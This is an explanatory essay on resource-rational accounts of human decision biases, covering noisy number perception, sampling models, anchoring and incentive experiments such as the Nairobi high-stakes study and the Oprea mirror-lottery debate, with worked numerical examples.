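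Economists have a related theory called rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s. It leaves out nerve cells and applies a penalty to each bit of information a person takes in, where one bit is enough to halve the range of possibilities. A buyer chooses how much to learn before acting, and learns only what should improve the decision by more than the penalty.

Suppose sofas vary in price over a range of £1,000 and books over a range of £20. To identify which £5 band a price falls in, a buyer must distinguish 200 possibilities for the sofa, which takes about 7.6 bits, but only four for the book, which takes 2 bits. Noticing a £5 saving therefore takes almost four times as much attention for the sofa, so she may overlook it there but pursue it when buying the book. To an observer, she would seem to value £5 inconsistently. As processing information takes less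 effort, she will notice more such savings, but she will notice all of them only when it takes none.

### Caution that comes from noise

People often refuse small bets even when the odds are in their favour. Expected-utility theory usually explains caution by supposing that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. This effect should be negligible over a few dollars. Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000 that a utility function curved enough to explain these refusals would also make people turn down extremely favourable large bets, which they don't seem to do.

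*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) suggests a different explanation, that people judge bets by intuition on the same rough mental scale they use to judge the number of dots on a screen without counting. When judging dots, they find 10 and 12 about as hard to tell apart as 100 and 120. The brain seems to place numbers on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, with some random error.

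Suppose someone can take either a sure amount C or a gamble that pays X with probability p and nothing otherwise. She wants only to win as much as possible on average.

1. Her brain represents the two amounts as noisy signals, r(X) = log X + noise and r(C) = log C + noise. The noise has standard deviation ν.
2. She knows roughly what amounts to expect. Their logarithms have standard deviation σ around some typical value. An unusually high signal is probably high partly by chance, so her best estimate lies between the signal and the typical value. The weight on the signal is b = σ²/(σ² + ν²), which reaches 1 as the noise vanishes. Her estimate of X is then a constant times e^(b·r(X)), and her estimate of C has the same form.
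3. She takes the gamble if p times her estimate of X exceeds her estimate of C. Taking logarithms, this means r(X) − r(C) > (1/b)·log(1/p).
4. The difference between the signals is log(X/C) on average. She therefore chooses the gamble more often than not only if

X/C > (1/p)^(1/b)

At p = 0.5 and b = 1, the gamble has to pay more than twice the sure amount, which is the fair price. At b = 0.8, it has to pay more than 2^1.25 ≈ 2.38 times as much. She looks afraid of risk even though she doesn't dislike it, because she has sensibly moved both estimates towards the typical amount, which makes X look closer to C than it is.

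The table applies the model to a choice between a sure $10 and an even chance of $22, which is worth $11 on average. It uses σ = 0.35, a value that Khaw and colleagues used to illustrate their results.

| Noise ν | b | Gamble must pay more than | Accepts the $22 gamble | Two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.50 | $40.00 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.175 | 0.80 | $23.78 | 38% | 47% |
| 0.0875 | 0.94 | $20.89 | 66% | 45% |
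| 0.044 | 0.98 | $20.22 | 91% | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | $20.00 | 100% | 0% |

Greater precision steadily reduces the bias, but it increases the variance before reducing it. At the highest noise level, the person refuses this gamble fairly reliably. When the noise halves, she becomes more than twice as likely to give different answers if asked twice. Her answers become consistent again only at much lower noise, when she chooses the better option.

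Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia students, who each made several hundred choices for real money. The sure amounts ran from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble paid up to four times as much, always with probability 0.58. The awkward numbers were meant to discourage exact arithmetic. The same choices came up repeatedly in random order. As the model predicts, the students' choices depended mainly on the ratio of the gamble's payoff to the sure amount (X/C), whatever the stakes, although the match was weaker when the sure amount was $31.40. Students who chose more randomly were also more cautious on average. Standard theories treat randomness and caution as separate traits and give no reason to expect them to be related.

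Other studies support the link. Garcia and colleagues replicated it and found that people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots were also more random and more cautious with gambles. Gerhardt and colleagues found that people became more risk-averse when they had to do another mental task at the same time. But the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) found that ability is related to mistakes and not to caution, and that random answers can look like caution on some tests of risk preference. This counts against the simple expectation that cleverer people will be less cautious, but it does not refute the model, because a test of general ability does not measure the noise in people's sense of numbers.

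The model also explains a contradiction in people's choices. Suppose someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. In a second version, she receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both times the options are $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second, much as in their disease problem. If $1,000 feels like less than twice $500, an even chance of winning $1,000 seems worse than a sure gain of $500, and an even chance of losing $1,000 seems better than a sure loss of $500. With perfect precision, the two versions would look the same to her.

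Khaw and colleagues accept that numerate adults can calculate such values exactly if they take care, so people could also remove the contradiction with pen and paper, without any change in their brains. They add that noise in how people perceive probabilities can produce choices like those in the Allais problem. More precision should remove those choices too, except when people stand by them after doing the arithmetic.

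The value of b depends only on the ratio of the noise to the spread of amounts. If noise grew in proportion to the spread, experience with a wider range of amounts would leave a person's bias unchanged. Frydman and Jin found that people choose less precisely when the amounts on offer vary more. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* reanalyzes their data and finds that imprecision grows less than proportionally with the range. Experience with a wider range should therefore reduce the bias somewhat, even though it makes absolute errors larger.

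### When circular preferences improve accuracy

In the examples so far, inconsistency is a side effect of noise. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argue that people may also use an inconsistent rule because it protects them against noise. In their model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each. At every step, she gives less weight to whichever option scores lower on that attribute.

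Three job candidates have scores on three attributes: A has 3, 2, 1; B has 2, 1, 3; and C has 1, 3, 2. Each has a total of 6. If a chooser compares two candidates at a time and halves the lower score on each attribute, A beats B by 5.5 (3 + 2 + 0.5) to 4.5 (1 + 0.5 + 3). B beats C and C beats A by the same score, so the preferences are circular.

Discounting helps when one candidate really is better. Suppose one has scores of 5, 4, 2 and the other 4, 2, 3. Their totals are 11 and 9, a gap of 2. If the person halves the lower score in each pair, the totals become 10 and 6, a gap of 4. Random error in the running totals, which Tsetsos and colleagues call late noise, is then less likely to reverse the result. But the rule discards information, so it makes choices worse when the only noise is in the scores. In their simulations, the best amount of discounting was zero without late noise and increased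 as late noise grew.

In one experiment, 28 people watched nine pairs of bars appear in quick succession and tried to choose the side with the greater average height. When the averages were equal but one side had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs, they chose that side 61 to 63 per cent of the time. This preference also caused errors when the averages differed, because people were more likely to miss the side with the greater average if it had the shorter bar in most pairs.

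A further experiment presented the bars as the qualities of job candidates and repeated the same comparisons many times. Eleven of the 21 participants showed a significant circle, usually choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But Regenwetter and colleagues' objection to earlier studies also applies here, because someone who switches equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB will make each of those choices two-thirds of the time. Only three people were intransitive under a stricter test that allows for such switching. Tsetsos and colleagues consider that test too conservative, because ordinary experimental noise can hide a real circle. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model*, a reply to their study, shows how to interpret the same model within random utility, a standard framework for noisy choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people discount losing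 values than that many of them hold circular preferences.

When the researchers gave people more time by slowing the bars to one pair a second, they still favoured the frequent winner about as much as before, and longer sequences strengthened this preference. Less late noise should weaken it, if people adjust to the change. People with more late noise discounted losing values more strongly, which fits the idea that they tune this discounting to their own noise.

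Less noise in the incoming scores would have the opposite effect. In the simulations, the best amount of discounting fell as this early noise rose. A person who saw the scores more clearly, but still added them up as unreliably as before, would do best to discount losing values more heavily, which would make her choices more circular.

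## Judging from a few samples

People's choices may vary because of noisy signals, but also because of how the mind calculates. Suppose a commuter must decide whether the bridge or the tunnel will be quicker. To answer exactly, she would have to consider every possible pattern of traffic and weigh each by its probability. She could instead imagine one morning's traffic and take whichever route is faster in it. If likely patterns come to mind more often than unlikely ones, the imagined morning is a sample from her beliefs.

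Her choices would match those of the full calculation if she drew enough samples. With only a few, they depend on which mornings come to mind, so she may choose differently tomorrow. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) proposes that variability in human behaviour may come mainly from this kind of computation rather than from noise in the senses. If so, more thinking could make people more consistent even if their nerve cells stayed just as noisy.

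### Choosing after one draw

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many draws a person should take when each one uses up time. Suppose that, given everything the commuter knows, the bridge is quicker with probability 0.7. She doesn't have this number to hand and can only imagine one morning at a time. If she imagines several and follows the majority, she takes the bridge with some probability q. Her chance of being right is then

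0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

With one draw, q is 0.7 and she is right 58 per cent of the time. With three draws, q is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and she is right 61 per cent of the time. If she faces the same choice in two separate sittings, her answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q).

The last two columns of the table show how many right choices she makes if she faces choices like this over and over, in a period long enough for 10,000 draws. Acting on a choice takes as long as 10 draws in one column and 100 in the other.

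| Draws per choice | Right | Two sittings differ | Right choices, acting takes 10 draw-times | Right choices, acting takes 100 draw-times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 50% | 50% | 500 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 527 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 61% | 34% | 472 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 63% | 27% | 423 | 60.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 22% | 382 | 60.7 |
| Full calculation | 70% | 0% | – | – |

When acting takes 10 draw-times, a choice with one draw takes 11, so she can make 909 choices and gets 527 right. With five draws she makes only 667 choices and gets 423 right. When acting takes 100 draw-times, the extra draws hardly slow her down, so she gets more right with five draws than with one, and slightly more with seven.

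These figures assume that mistakes carry no penalty. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, five draws are best even when acting takes 10 draw-times. But 0.7 is close to the probability at which extra draws help most. Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities and found that, even with such a penalty, one draw is best whenever acting takes less than 10 draw-times. They speculate that acting takes about 10 draw-times in a typical laboratory task, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility takes a few tenths of a second.

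If the commuter could imagine traffic in a tenth of the time but still took as long to act, her best number of draws would rise from one to seven, and her decisions at the two sittings would differ 22 per cent of the time instead of 42. If she could also act in a tenth of the time, one draw would still be best. Similarly, a person who speeds up at everything gains no new reason to check her decisions for contradictions.

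People's guesses resemble samples. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to guess a cake's total baking time, given that it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer matched the best prediction from real baking times. The spread of people's answers matched the spread of plausible times, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes.

Michael Mozer and colleagues suggested instead that each person may know about only a few cakes. Such a person would keep giving the same wrong answer however long she thought. Vul and colleagues reply that a person's two guesses differ more when more time passes between them, and that guesses also differ more in people with less working memory. Fixed beliefs would not explain these findings, which suggest that people reuse cases they still remember.

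People also seem to take more draws when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues compared 25 experiments in which participants predicted which of two outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of draws from how reliably participants picked the more likely outcome. These estimates rose with the money participants could gain by picking it (a correlation of 0.61). The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that people think more when doing so would benefit them more.

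### Anchoring as adjustment stopped early

Drawing a plausible case directly is often hard. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method, instead starts from any guess and changes it in small random steps, favouring changes that make it more plausible. After many steps, the current guess is a fair draw from the plausible values, whatever the first guess was. Before then, it is biased towards the first guess. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) proposed that people use a process of this kind and sensibly stop it early.

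They studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number the person already had in mind. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel. People then estimated the percentage, and their estimates were higher when the wheel had shown a high number.

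Suppose someone estimates the length of a journey and her first guess is 20 minutes too high. Each adjustment closes, on average, a fifth of the remaining gap, so after n adjustments the gap is

20 × 0.8ⁿ

She loses one point for every minute of error and one for every adjustment. Another adjustment is worthwhile only if it removes more than a minute, so the gap must be above five minutes. She therefore stops after seven adjustments, with an estimate 4.2 minutes too high. If she had started 20 minutes too low, she would have stopped 4.2 minutes too low, so the two starting points lead to answers 8.4 minutes apart.

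If the penalty for each adjustment were a tenth of a point, she would make 17 adjustments, and the two answers would be only 0.9 minutes apart. The bias shrinks roughly in line with the penalty per adjustment.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, review experiments in which time pressure, a second mental task and alcohol all made people adjust less. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, directly tested the effect of penalties for time and error. They asked people to predict when a commuter would catch a bus, given the timetable, ten past departures and the commuter's arrival time. Participants lost 30 points for each second they took in some rounds and 10 points for each unit of error in others. In the remaining rounds they faced both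 penalties or neither.

The table shows how far people moved from their starting point towards the correct answer. In the first experiment (24 people analysed), the researchers inferred the starting point from the pattern of answers. In the second (43 people analysed), they supplied a starting point by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time.

| Penalty | Own starting point | Supplied starting point |
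|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 30% |
| Errors only | 58% | 44% |
| Time only | 20% | 25% |
| Both | 43% | 32% |

People adjusted most when only errors carried a penalty and least when only time did, as the theory predicts. In the second experiment, supplying a later time also raised the average prediction from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes.

The percentages exaggerate the bias, because a computer picked each departure at random from those still possible, so even an ideal forecaster would have moved less than the full distance towards it. The differences between penalties are better evidence, because the task was otherwise the same. But with only two levels of each penalty, the experiments cannot show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between quick and careful modes. In other anchoring experiments, paying people for accuracy has had mixed effects.

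### Imagining the worst

A few draws can easily miss a rare but important event. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who imagines five rounds will imagine surviving all of them 40 per cent of the time.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, propose that people deal with this by imagining extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. In this procedure, called utility-weighted sampling, the chance of imagining an outcome o is

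q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o, u(o) is its utility, and ū is the average utility of past events. The person then partly corrects for the distortion by giving extreme outcomes less weight when she adds up what she imagined.

Suppose someone is offered a bet with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 5 points and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. On average the bet loses about 5 points, so she should refuse it. If she imagines five outcomes in proportion to their probability, she will miss the loss about 95 per cent of the time and accept.

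With utility weighting and ū = 0, the loss gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the gain 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so she imagines the loss about 67 per cent of the time. After the correction, one imagined loss cancels one imagined gain, so she refuses if most of her five draws are losses, which happens 79 per cent of the time. Without the weighting, she would need 157 draws to refuse as often.

But if she judges how common the loss is by how easily it comes to mind, she will greatly overestimate its frequency. The theory therefore predicts that the more extreme an event is, good or bad, the more people overestimate its frequency. In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, Lieder reports this pattern in people's ratings. News coverage could produce it too, because journalists report plane crashes and lottery wins far more often than ordinary days. Drawing more samples would correct a distortion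 caused by weighting but not one caused by the news.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Estimating a probability well takes far more samples than making a good choice. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that someone would need more than 25,000 samples to be almost certain that their estimate was within 0.02 of the true probability. People who use only a few should not take the results at face value. For example, if someone imagines throwing at a fairground coconut once and knocking it down, the raw frequency of success is 100 per cent.

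Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people hedge, as if they had seen β extra successes and β extra failures. After S successes in N draws, the estimate is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, a single success gives 2/3. Suppose that in the one imagined throw the ball hits the coconut and knocks it off. "Hit" gets a probability of 2/3, "hit and knocked off" also gets 2/3, and "hit but not knocked off" gets 1/3. The last two add up to 1, when they should add up to 2/3, the probability of "hit".

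Hedging makes estimates more accurate on average, but it pulls all of them towards one half. For an event and its opposite, the distortions cancel and the average estimates add up to 100 per cent, as they generally do in experiments. But with four equally likely outcomes and β = 1, the average estimates add up to 117 per cent after 10 draws and 102 per cent after 100. People's separate estimates of the probability of death from heart attack, cancer and other natural causes also add up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole.

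The theory also offers an explanation of the Linda problem. Checking an imagined case for two features takes more work than checking it for one, so people may use fewer draws for "feminist bank teller" than for "bank teller". Suppose their true beliefs are 4 per cent for "feminist bank teller" and 5 per cent for "bank teller". With β = 1, and five draws for the first and ten for the second, the average estimates are 17 and 12.5 per cent, so "feminist bank teller" seems more likely.

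A different hedge would keep the averages coherent without any extra draws. In the example with four outcomes, a person could add half an imaginary case to each, and the estimates would always add up to 100 per cent. But she would have to work out how many outcomes each question involves, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that real questions are often too vague for this. For example, it may be unclear whether a coconut that breaks when it falls counts as a success. Using the same rule for every question may be simpler and more robust.

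Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain such biases by random noise in reasoning. In their theory, called probability theory plus noise, people recall past cases and count them correctly but misread each one with probability d. They may take a success for a failure or the reverse. The average estimate of an event with probability P is then

(1 − 2d)·P + d

This matches the average for the hedging theory if d = β/(N + 2β), where N is the number of draws and d is the share of cases misread. With ten draws and β = 1, d is about 8.3 per cent.

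The effect of more draws depends on the theory. Under hedging, the imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate. Under misreading, more cases make the estimate steadier but do not change its average, so the estimates for the four outcomes would still add up to 117 per cent after a million cases. Reading each case three times and going with the majority would help more. If the misreadings were independent, this would reduce the error rate from 8.3 to about 2 per cent.

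To compare the theories, Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about the weather in England, including conditional questions such as how likely it is to be icy if it is frosty. They then calculated several combinations of the answers that both probability theory and the misreading theory predict will average zero. For two pairs of closely related descriptions, seven of the eight results differed from zero, in the directions the hedging theory predicted. The hedging theory also best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 people.

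The spread of each person's answers was less favourable to hedging. Hedging did better than misreading only when the researchers assumed at most about 17 draws. In a second experiment, with less closely related descriptions, misreading did better once they allowed 24 or more. Some people give steady but incoherent answers, which hedging has trouble explaining because the many draws needed for steady answers would also make them nearly coherent. Rounding might explain these answers without any misreading, since a person who rounds everything between 65 and 70 up to 70 will look both steady and biased. It is therefore uncertain whether more draws would remove this kind of incoherence.

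Both theories may leave some cases unexplained. Crupi and Tentori (2016) challenged Costello and Watts's claim that their theory explains several well-known biases. People sometimes rank two possibilities one way when they judge each together with a third fact, and the opposite way when they take that fact as given. Zhu and colleagues accept that their basic model cannot produce this reversal.

### What more draws leave in place

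Extra draws shrink some errors faster than others. Quadrupling the number of independent draws halves the random scatter of an estimate, while doubling the number of draws roughly halves the effect of hedging. The effect of a starting point falls by a fixed share with every adjustment. However, these improvements only bring people's estimates closer to what they already believe.

If the commuter's beliefs are wrong, more draws can make her choices more consistent but less accurate. Suppose she still imagines the bridge winning 70 per cent of the time, but roadworks have cut its real chance to 40 per cent. She is right 46 per cent of the time with one draw, 43 per cent with five, and 40 per cent with the full calculation. As the draws increase, the chance that she chooses differently in two sittings falls from 42 per cent with one draw to zero with the full calculation.

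Draws that resemble one another are also less useful. When people name animals as they come to mind, consecutive answers tend to be related. In a simple chain where each draw has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, 90 draws are about as informative as 10 independent ones. Someone who samples this way can still get an accurate answer by thinking for longer, because draws further apart in the chain are less alike.

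Thinking longer doesn't remove an error that all of a person's guesses share. Suppose half the variance of each guess comes from the news she read that morning. Averaging a hundred guesses removes almost all of the other half but none of the shared part, so she may still give a different answer next week, after reading different news. Averaging many answers from one language model would have the same limit if they shared an error.

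The wording of a question can also change which cases come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", and how many had "n" as their sixth letter. Estimates were higher for "ing", although every such word also has "n" in that position. A longer search could correct this, because people know the missing words but don't think of them. But a mechanic who has never heard of a particular fault will not think of it, however many samples she draws. She has to learn about it from a manual, a colleague or a car that her usual repairs don't fix.

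## Whether more time, money and reflection reduce human biases

If people contradict themselves because thinking takes time and effort, they should contradict themselves less often when they have plenty of time and a good reason to use it. Researchers can test this by removing the deadline, raising the reward for a right answer, or pointing out a contradiction and letting the person think again.

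### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered some students in Nairobi more than a month's income for a correct answer. All 1,236 students first answered two questions on one bias with no bonus, then two questions on a different bias with a bonus. About half could earn a standard bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (roughly $1.30), and the rest could earn 13,000 shillings, which was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000. The bonus depended on one of the two paid questions, picked at random. Students had up to 100 minutes for the whole session, and nobody used all of it.

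The questions covered four well-known biases.

- *Neglect of base rates.* One per cent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? The answer is about 8 per cent, but most people say far more. In an easier version, students saw the same facts as numbers of women, with a diagram.
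- *Failure to test a rule.* Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Which ones should you turn over to check that every even card has a green back? The answer is 8 and brown, but people often turn over the green card, which cannot break the rule. In an easier version, the cards stand for drinkers in a bar and the student has to enforce a minimum age of 18.
- *Hasty intuition.* A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10, but the answer is 5. A second puzzle had the same kind of trap.
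- *Anchoring.* Each student worked out a number from their phone number and year of birth, which came to about 20 or about 80. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated the time. Other students answered similar questions.

The table shows the share of right answers. For base rates, answers within five percentage points counted as right. The last two columns compare very high pay with standard pay.

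| Task | Right, no bonus | Right, standard pay | Change with very high pay | Extra time with very high pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball and similar puzzle | 34% | 38% | +9.9 points | 35% |
| Base rates, percentages | 11% | 11% | −2.7 points | 47% |
| Base rates, counts and diagram | 25% | 25% | +7.5 points | 52% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | −4.8 points | 30% |
| Cards, drinkers in a bar | 53% | 59% | +2.8 points | 28% |

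Overall, students spent about 40 per cent longer on each question when the bonus was very high. Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, they spent 24 per cent longer but were just as biased. Raising the starting number by 60 raised the average estimate by about 29 with the standard bonus and about 30 with the very high one.

The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than four points on the percentage version of the base-rate question and three points on the abstract card task. The results for the easier versions are less certain, since the data allow for gains of up to 18 and 14 points. The comparison with no bonus is also weaker, because the unpaid questions always came first.

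The result surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict the result from the scores in the unpaid condition. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25 per cent with standard pay and by another 25 per cent with very high pay.

### Why the students stopped thinking

Among students with the same pay, each extra minute on a question went with a chance of being right about one percentage point higher. That sounds negligible, but a minute could still be worth a lot at the highest pay. Each question had a one-in-two chance of counting, so a minute was worth

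0.01 × 0.5 × 13,000 = 65 shillings

A student who earns 12,000 shillings from 160 hours of work makes 75 shillings an hour. Students who weighed effort against reward should have spent much longer than the average extra 72 seconds, unless they found thinking very unpleasant. However, the one-point figure is only a correlation, so it may overstate what the extra minutes were worth.

Many students may have stopped because they thought they had finished. They rated their confidence on the puzzles and card tasks at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of their answers were wrong. Thinking until the expected gain is no longer worth the effort works only if people can judge how likely they are to be wrong. Overconfident people would stop too soon, however much time they had.

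Confidence hardly rose with the bonus, so Enke and colleagues also suggest that some students may have sensed that extra effort was not helping. Those students would have lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and more time would only have let them repeat the same reasoning.

The anchoring result directly challenges Lieder and Griffiths's explanation of the bias, which is that people stop adjusting their estimates when further adjustment is no longer worthwhile. If the person in the earlier journey example lost 100 points per minute of error instead of one, she would make 27 adjustments instead of seven. Her answers from a high and a low starting point would be 0.1 minutes apart instead of 8.4, so the bias should almost vanish. Enke and colleagues conclude that their study tests and rejects this mechanism.

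In the bus experiments, by contrast, people adjusted more when errors carried a penalty. They could check a guess against past departures, whereas a student who has no idea how far away Jupiter is has much less information to use. The Nairobi bonus also required an estimate within two of the right answer, so a student who reduced her error from 30 minutes to 15 still earned no bonus. The Nairobi result shows that higher stakes do not generally remove anchoring, but it is weaker evidence about cases where people know enough to improve their first guess.

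### What a second thought repairs

Thinking again does help with some errors. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater when more time passed between the guesses. Averaging works to the extent that a person's errors fall on both sides of the truth. If the right answer is 30 and someone guesses 40 and then 24, the average is 32, which is closer than either guess. If they guess 40 and then 36, the average is 38, which is further off than the second guess.

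Errors on the bat-and-ball problem are harder to correct, even though anyone can check the answer with one addition. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120, not the 110 stated in the problem. Very high pay seems to have led some of the Nairobi students to make this check, but more than half of the students' answers to the two puzzles were still wrong at that pay.

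Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick have studied many variations of the bat-and-ball problem and found that many people miss the answer even with ample time or hints. Someone told that 10 is wrong no longer has to notice the error, but still has to work out the right answer. They may not know how to turn the problem's two sentences into an equation, or they may read "costs 100 more" as "costs 100" each time they reread it.

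### Help that works better than money

Presenting the questions differently raised accuracy far more than multiplying the bonus by 100. Across all levels of pay, participants got 14 per cent of answers right on the abstract card task, compared with 57 per cent when the cards stood for drinkers. When the base-rate questions used counts and a diagram instead of percentages, the share of right answers rose from 11 to 26 per cent.

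A defender of the resource account could say that the easier versions need less computation. This is plausible for the base-rate question. A student given the counts can see that, of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and a positive result, while 95 have a positive result without cancer. She only has to divide 8 by the 103 positive results. A student given percentages has to work out these numbers herself.

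It is less plausible for the cards. Both versions have four cards and one rule, and require the same logical steps. They differ in the knowledge that the student brings to the task. She already knows that a bartender should check the 16-year-old's glass and can ignore what the 25-year-old is drinking. With the abstract cards, she would have to work out for herself that she should look for a case that breaks the rule. A person who has never learned to do this may spend the extra time looking for cases that fit it.

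### Risk attitudes without risk

The Nairobi questions had right answers, but it is less clear what counts as an error in a choice between gambles, because a cautious choice may simply express a dislike of risk. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) describes common patterns in such choices. People tend to overvalue a small chance of a gain and undervalue a large chance of one. They tend to treat a small chance of a loss as worse than it is, and a large chance as less bad. They also give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. If these patterns are tastes, there is no reason to expect more thinking to remove them.

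Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns depend on risk at all. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes in dollars. In one set, ten boxes held $25 each and the others were empty. When the set was a lottery, the participant would receive the contents of one box opened at random. When it was what Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100. This mirror pays $2.50 for certain, so it is worth exactly that much however much a person likes or dislikes risk.

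The 184 people in the main experiment nevertheless overvalued it. They also undervalued the mirror with $25 in 90 of its boxes, which is worth $22.50, and they made the opposite errors with losses. These errors were about 97 per cent as large as the corresponding departures from average value in the lotteries, and 80 per cent as large in tasks that mixed gains with losses. People who showed the pattern strongly with mirrors also tended to show it strongly with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62).

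Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a complex option is worth. He allowed that such mistakes may be the best a person can do given the effort of calculating. If so, the patterns would be resource-rational, and someone who could calculate effortlessly should not show them.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute Oprea's results to a confusing experiment instead. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on comprehension questions about the rules. Among the rest, the median value for each mirror was at or near its true worth, but the median values for lotteries still followed prospect theory. Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants valued some option above a strictly better one,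 compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

Careless answers can produce the pattern by themselves. Suppose 80 out of 100 people value both mirrors correctly and the other 20 answer at random between $0 and $25. The average answer will be $4.50 for the $2.50 mirror and $20.50 for the $22.50 mirror. The group seems to overvalue the first and undervalue the second, although nobody in it has that tendency. The medians stay at $2.50 and $22.50. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, since someone who answers at random with mirrors will probably do so with lotteries too.

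In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) points out that the questions were meant to train people, and mistakes fell sharply as participants were corrected. Excluding anyone who made even one mistake therefore discards many people who had learned the rules. Even among those who made no mistakes, the average values given to mirrors departed from their true worth in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with the values given to lotteries remained. About three-quarters of all departures were in that direction.

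However, the direction of the errors doesn't show whether people misunderstood the rules or calculated imprecisely. Someone who misunderstood the rules and answered at random between $0 and $25 would overvalue the $2.50 mirror nine times out of ten. Someone with only a rough sense of the mirror's worth would also tend to overvalue it, because she would do well to move her estimate towards typical amounts, as in Khaw and colleagues' model of noisy numbers. More careful calculation would help the person with the rough sense, but the person who misunderstood the rules mainly needs better instructions.

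Experiments that ask people to choose between two options, rather than name a price, have not resolved the dispute. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically, but Data Colada reports one by George Wu in which people treated them very differently.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, checked what people thought they were choosing. In a typical risky task, a participant chose between $23 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $30. In the matching riskless task, the second option paid 0.8 × $30 = $24 for certain, but the participant had to do the multiplication. The simple option, $23 in this example, was a dollar higher than the product in half the tasks and a dollar lower in the other half, so someone who always took the larger amount in the riskless tasks would choose it half the time.

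Two-thirds of the 999 participants filled in a table of possible payments and their probabilities before each choice. They chose the simple option 71 per cent of the time when they described a riskless task as if it involved risk, 53 per cent of the time when they did not, and 74 per cent of the time in the real gambles. A later experiment used a format closer to Oprea's and reminded participants that there was no risk. In its riskless tasks, participants also chose the simple option 53 per cent of the time.

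Participants in that later experiment still picked the smaller amount 27 per cent of the time, so the calculations were hard enough to cause many errors. But once people knew there was no risk, their errors no longer looked much like caution. This is good evidence that difficulty alone does not explain why people avoid small gambles. Bernheim and colleagues did not study losses, so their results count less against Oprea's explanation of how people treat losses.

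### Choices people stand by

Bernheim and colleagues also tested a close relative of the Allais choices. Dividing both probabilities by five turns a choice between $23 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $30 into a choice between a 20 per cent chance of $23 and a 16 per cent chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this division scales both sides of the comparison equally, so anyone who prefers the $23 in the first choice should prefer it in the second. People chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often after the reduction, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

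Misunderstanding does not seem to cause the gap, which was 15 points when people had filled in the tables correctly and only 8 points when they had not. But a person could understand each gamble perfectly and still not notice the conflict, because they never compared the two choices.

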